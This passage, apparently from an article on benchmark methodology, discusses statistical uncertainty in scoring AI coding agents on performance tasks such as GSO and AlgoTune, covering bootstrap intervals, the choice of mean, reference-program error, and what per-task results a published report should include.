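In the earlier example, the agent matches the expert on 100 tasks and has a ratio of 0.001 on one more. About 37% of the resampled sets leave out the bad task, and a few include it three or more times. The interval runs from 0.97 to 1 for the arithmetic mean, from 0.81 to 1 for the geometric mean, and from 0.03 to 1 for the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of 0.09 exactly describes these 101 results but is nearly useless for predicting the agent's score on another 101 tasks.

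Drawing tasks separately assumes that they are independent. In GSO, 70 of the 102 tasks come from two libraries, NumPy and pandas, and an agent that does well on one task from a library may also do well on that library's other tasks. Drawing whole libraries instead of single tasks accounts for this dependence, but GSO has only ten libraries, so the interval would be rough.

Agents also produce different programs when they repeat a task. If evaluators have several runs per task, they can draw tasks first and then runs within each task. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between tasks and another 0.5 between runs of the same task. With 50 tasks and one run each, the standard error of the arithmetic mean is 0.10. Four runs per task reduce it to 0.08, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.07. Doubling the tasks to 100, with one run each, also reduces it to 0.07.

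Ma and colleagues timed the same patches three times, and each agent's total changed by less than 1%. They concluded that the differences in their ranking reflect capability rather than measurement noise. The test rules out timing noise on their machine as the main explanation. But each agent attempted each task only once, so the test doesn't measure how much a second attempt would change the totals. Removing one task also changes Opus 4.5's score by half.

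The reference is uncertain too. Suppose a program by another equally good expert would typically differ in speed from the benchmark's reference program by a factor of 1.5. If these differences are independent across 100 tasks, they add an uncertainty of about 8% either way to the geometric mean, so a mean of 1.05 would be weak evidence that an agent beats experts in general. Adding tasks doesn't reduce an error shared by all the references, such as a slow software setting.

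When we compare two agents by their geometric means, errors in the reference times cancel because both agents' ratios contain the same reference time for each task. They don't cancel with the arithmetic or harmonic mean, because the reference time also affects each task's weight. An evaluator with results from several experts can randomly draw one result per task in each bootstrap round and use it for all agents.

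### What to publish

Others can check how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule only if they have the results for each task. Chen and colleagues had to leave SWE-Perf out of their comparison of scoring rules because comparable agent results weren't public. Dong and colleagues couldn't test giving credit for results better than the reference on METR's tasks because the released scores were already capped. AlgoTune's final speedups are public, so others could convert them to passes and failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* page uses a speedup of 1 as the threshold, and Dong and colleagues used 1.1.

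A report that others can re-score should include:

- the raw score of every run on every task, in its original units, with invalid runs marked and the reason for each failure
- the baseline and reference programs, with their dates, repeated timings and the machine used
- the exact formula, including any floor or clip and the treatment of failed and missing runs
- each task's share of the total, and whether its reference held up on other machines
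- the agent's version, budget and number of attempts
- an interval for the total, with a note of whether it covers tasks, runs, references or only repeated timing
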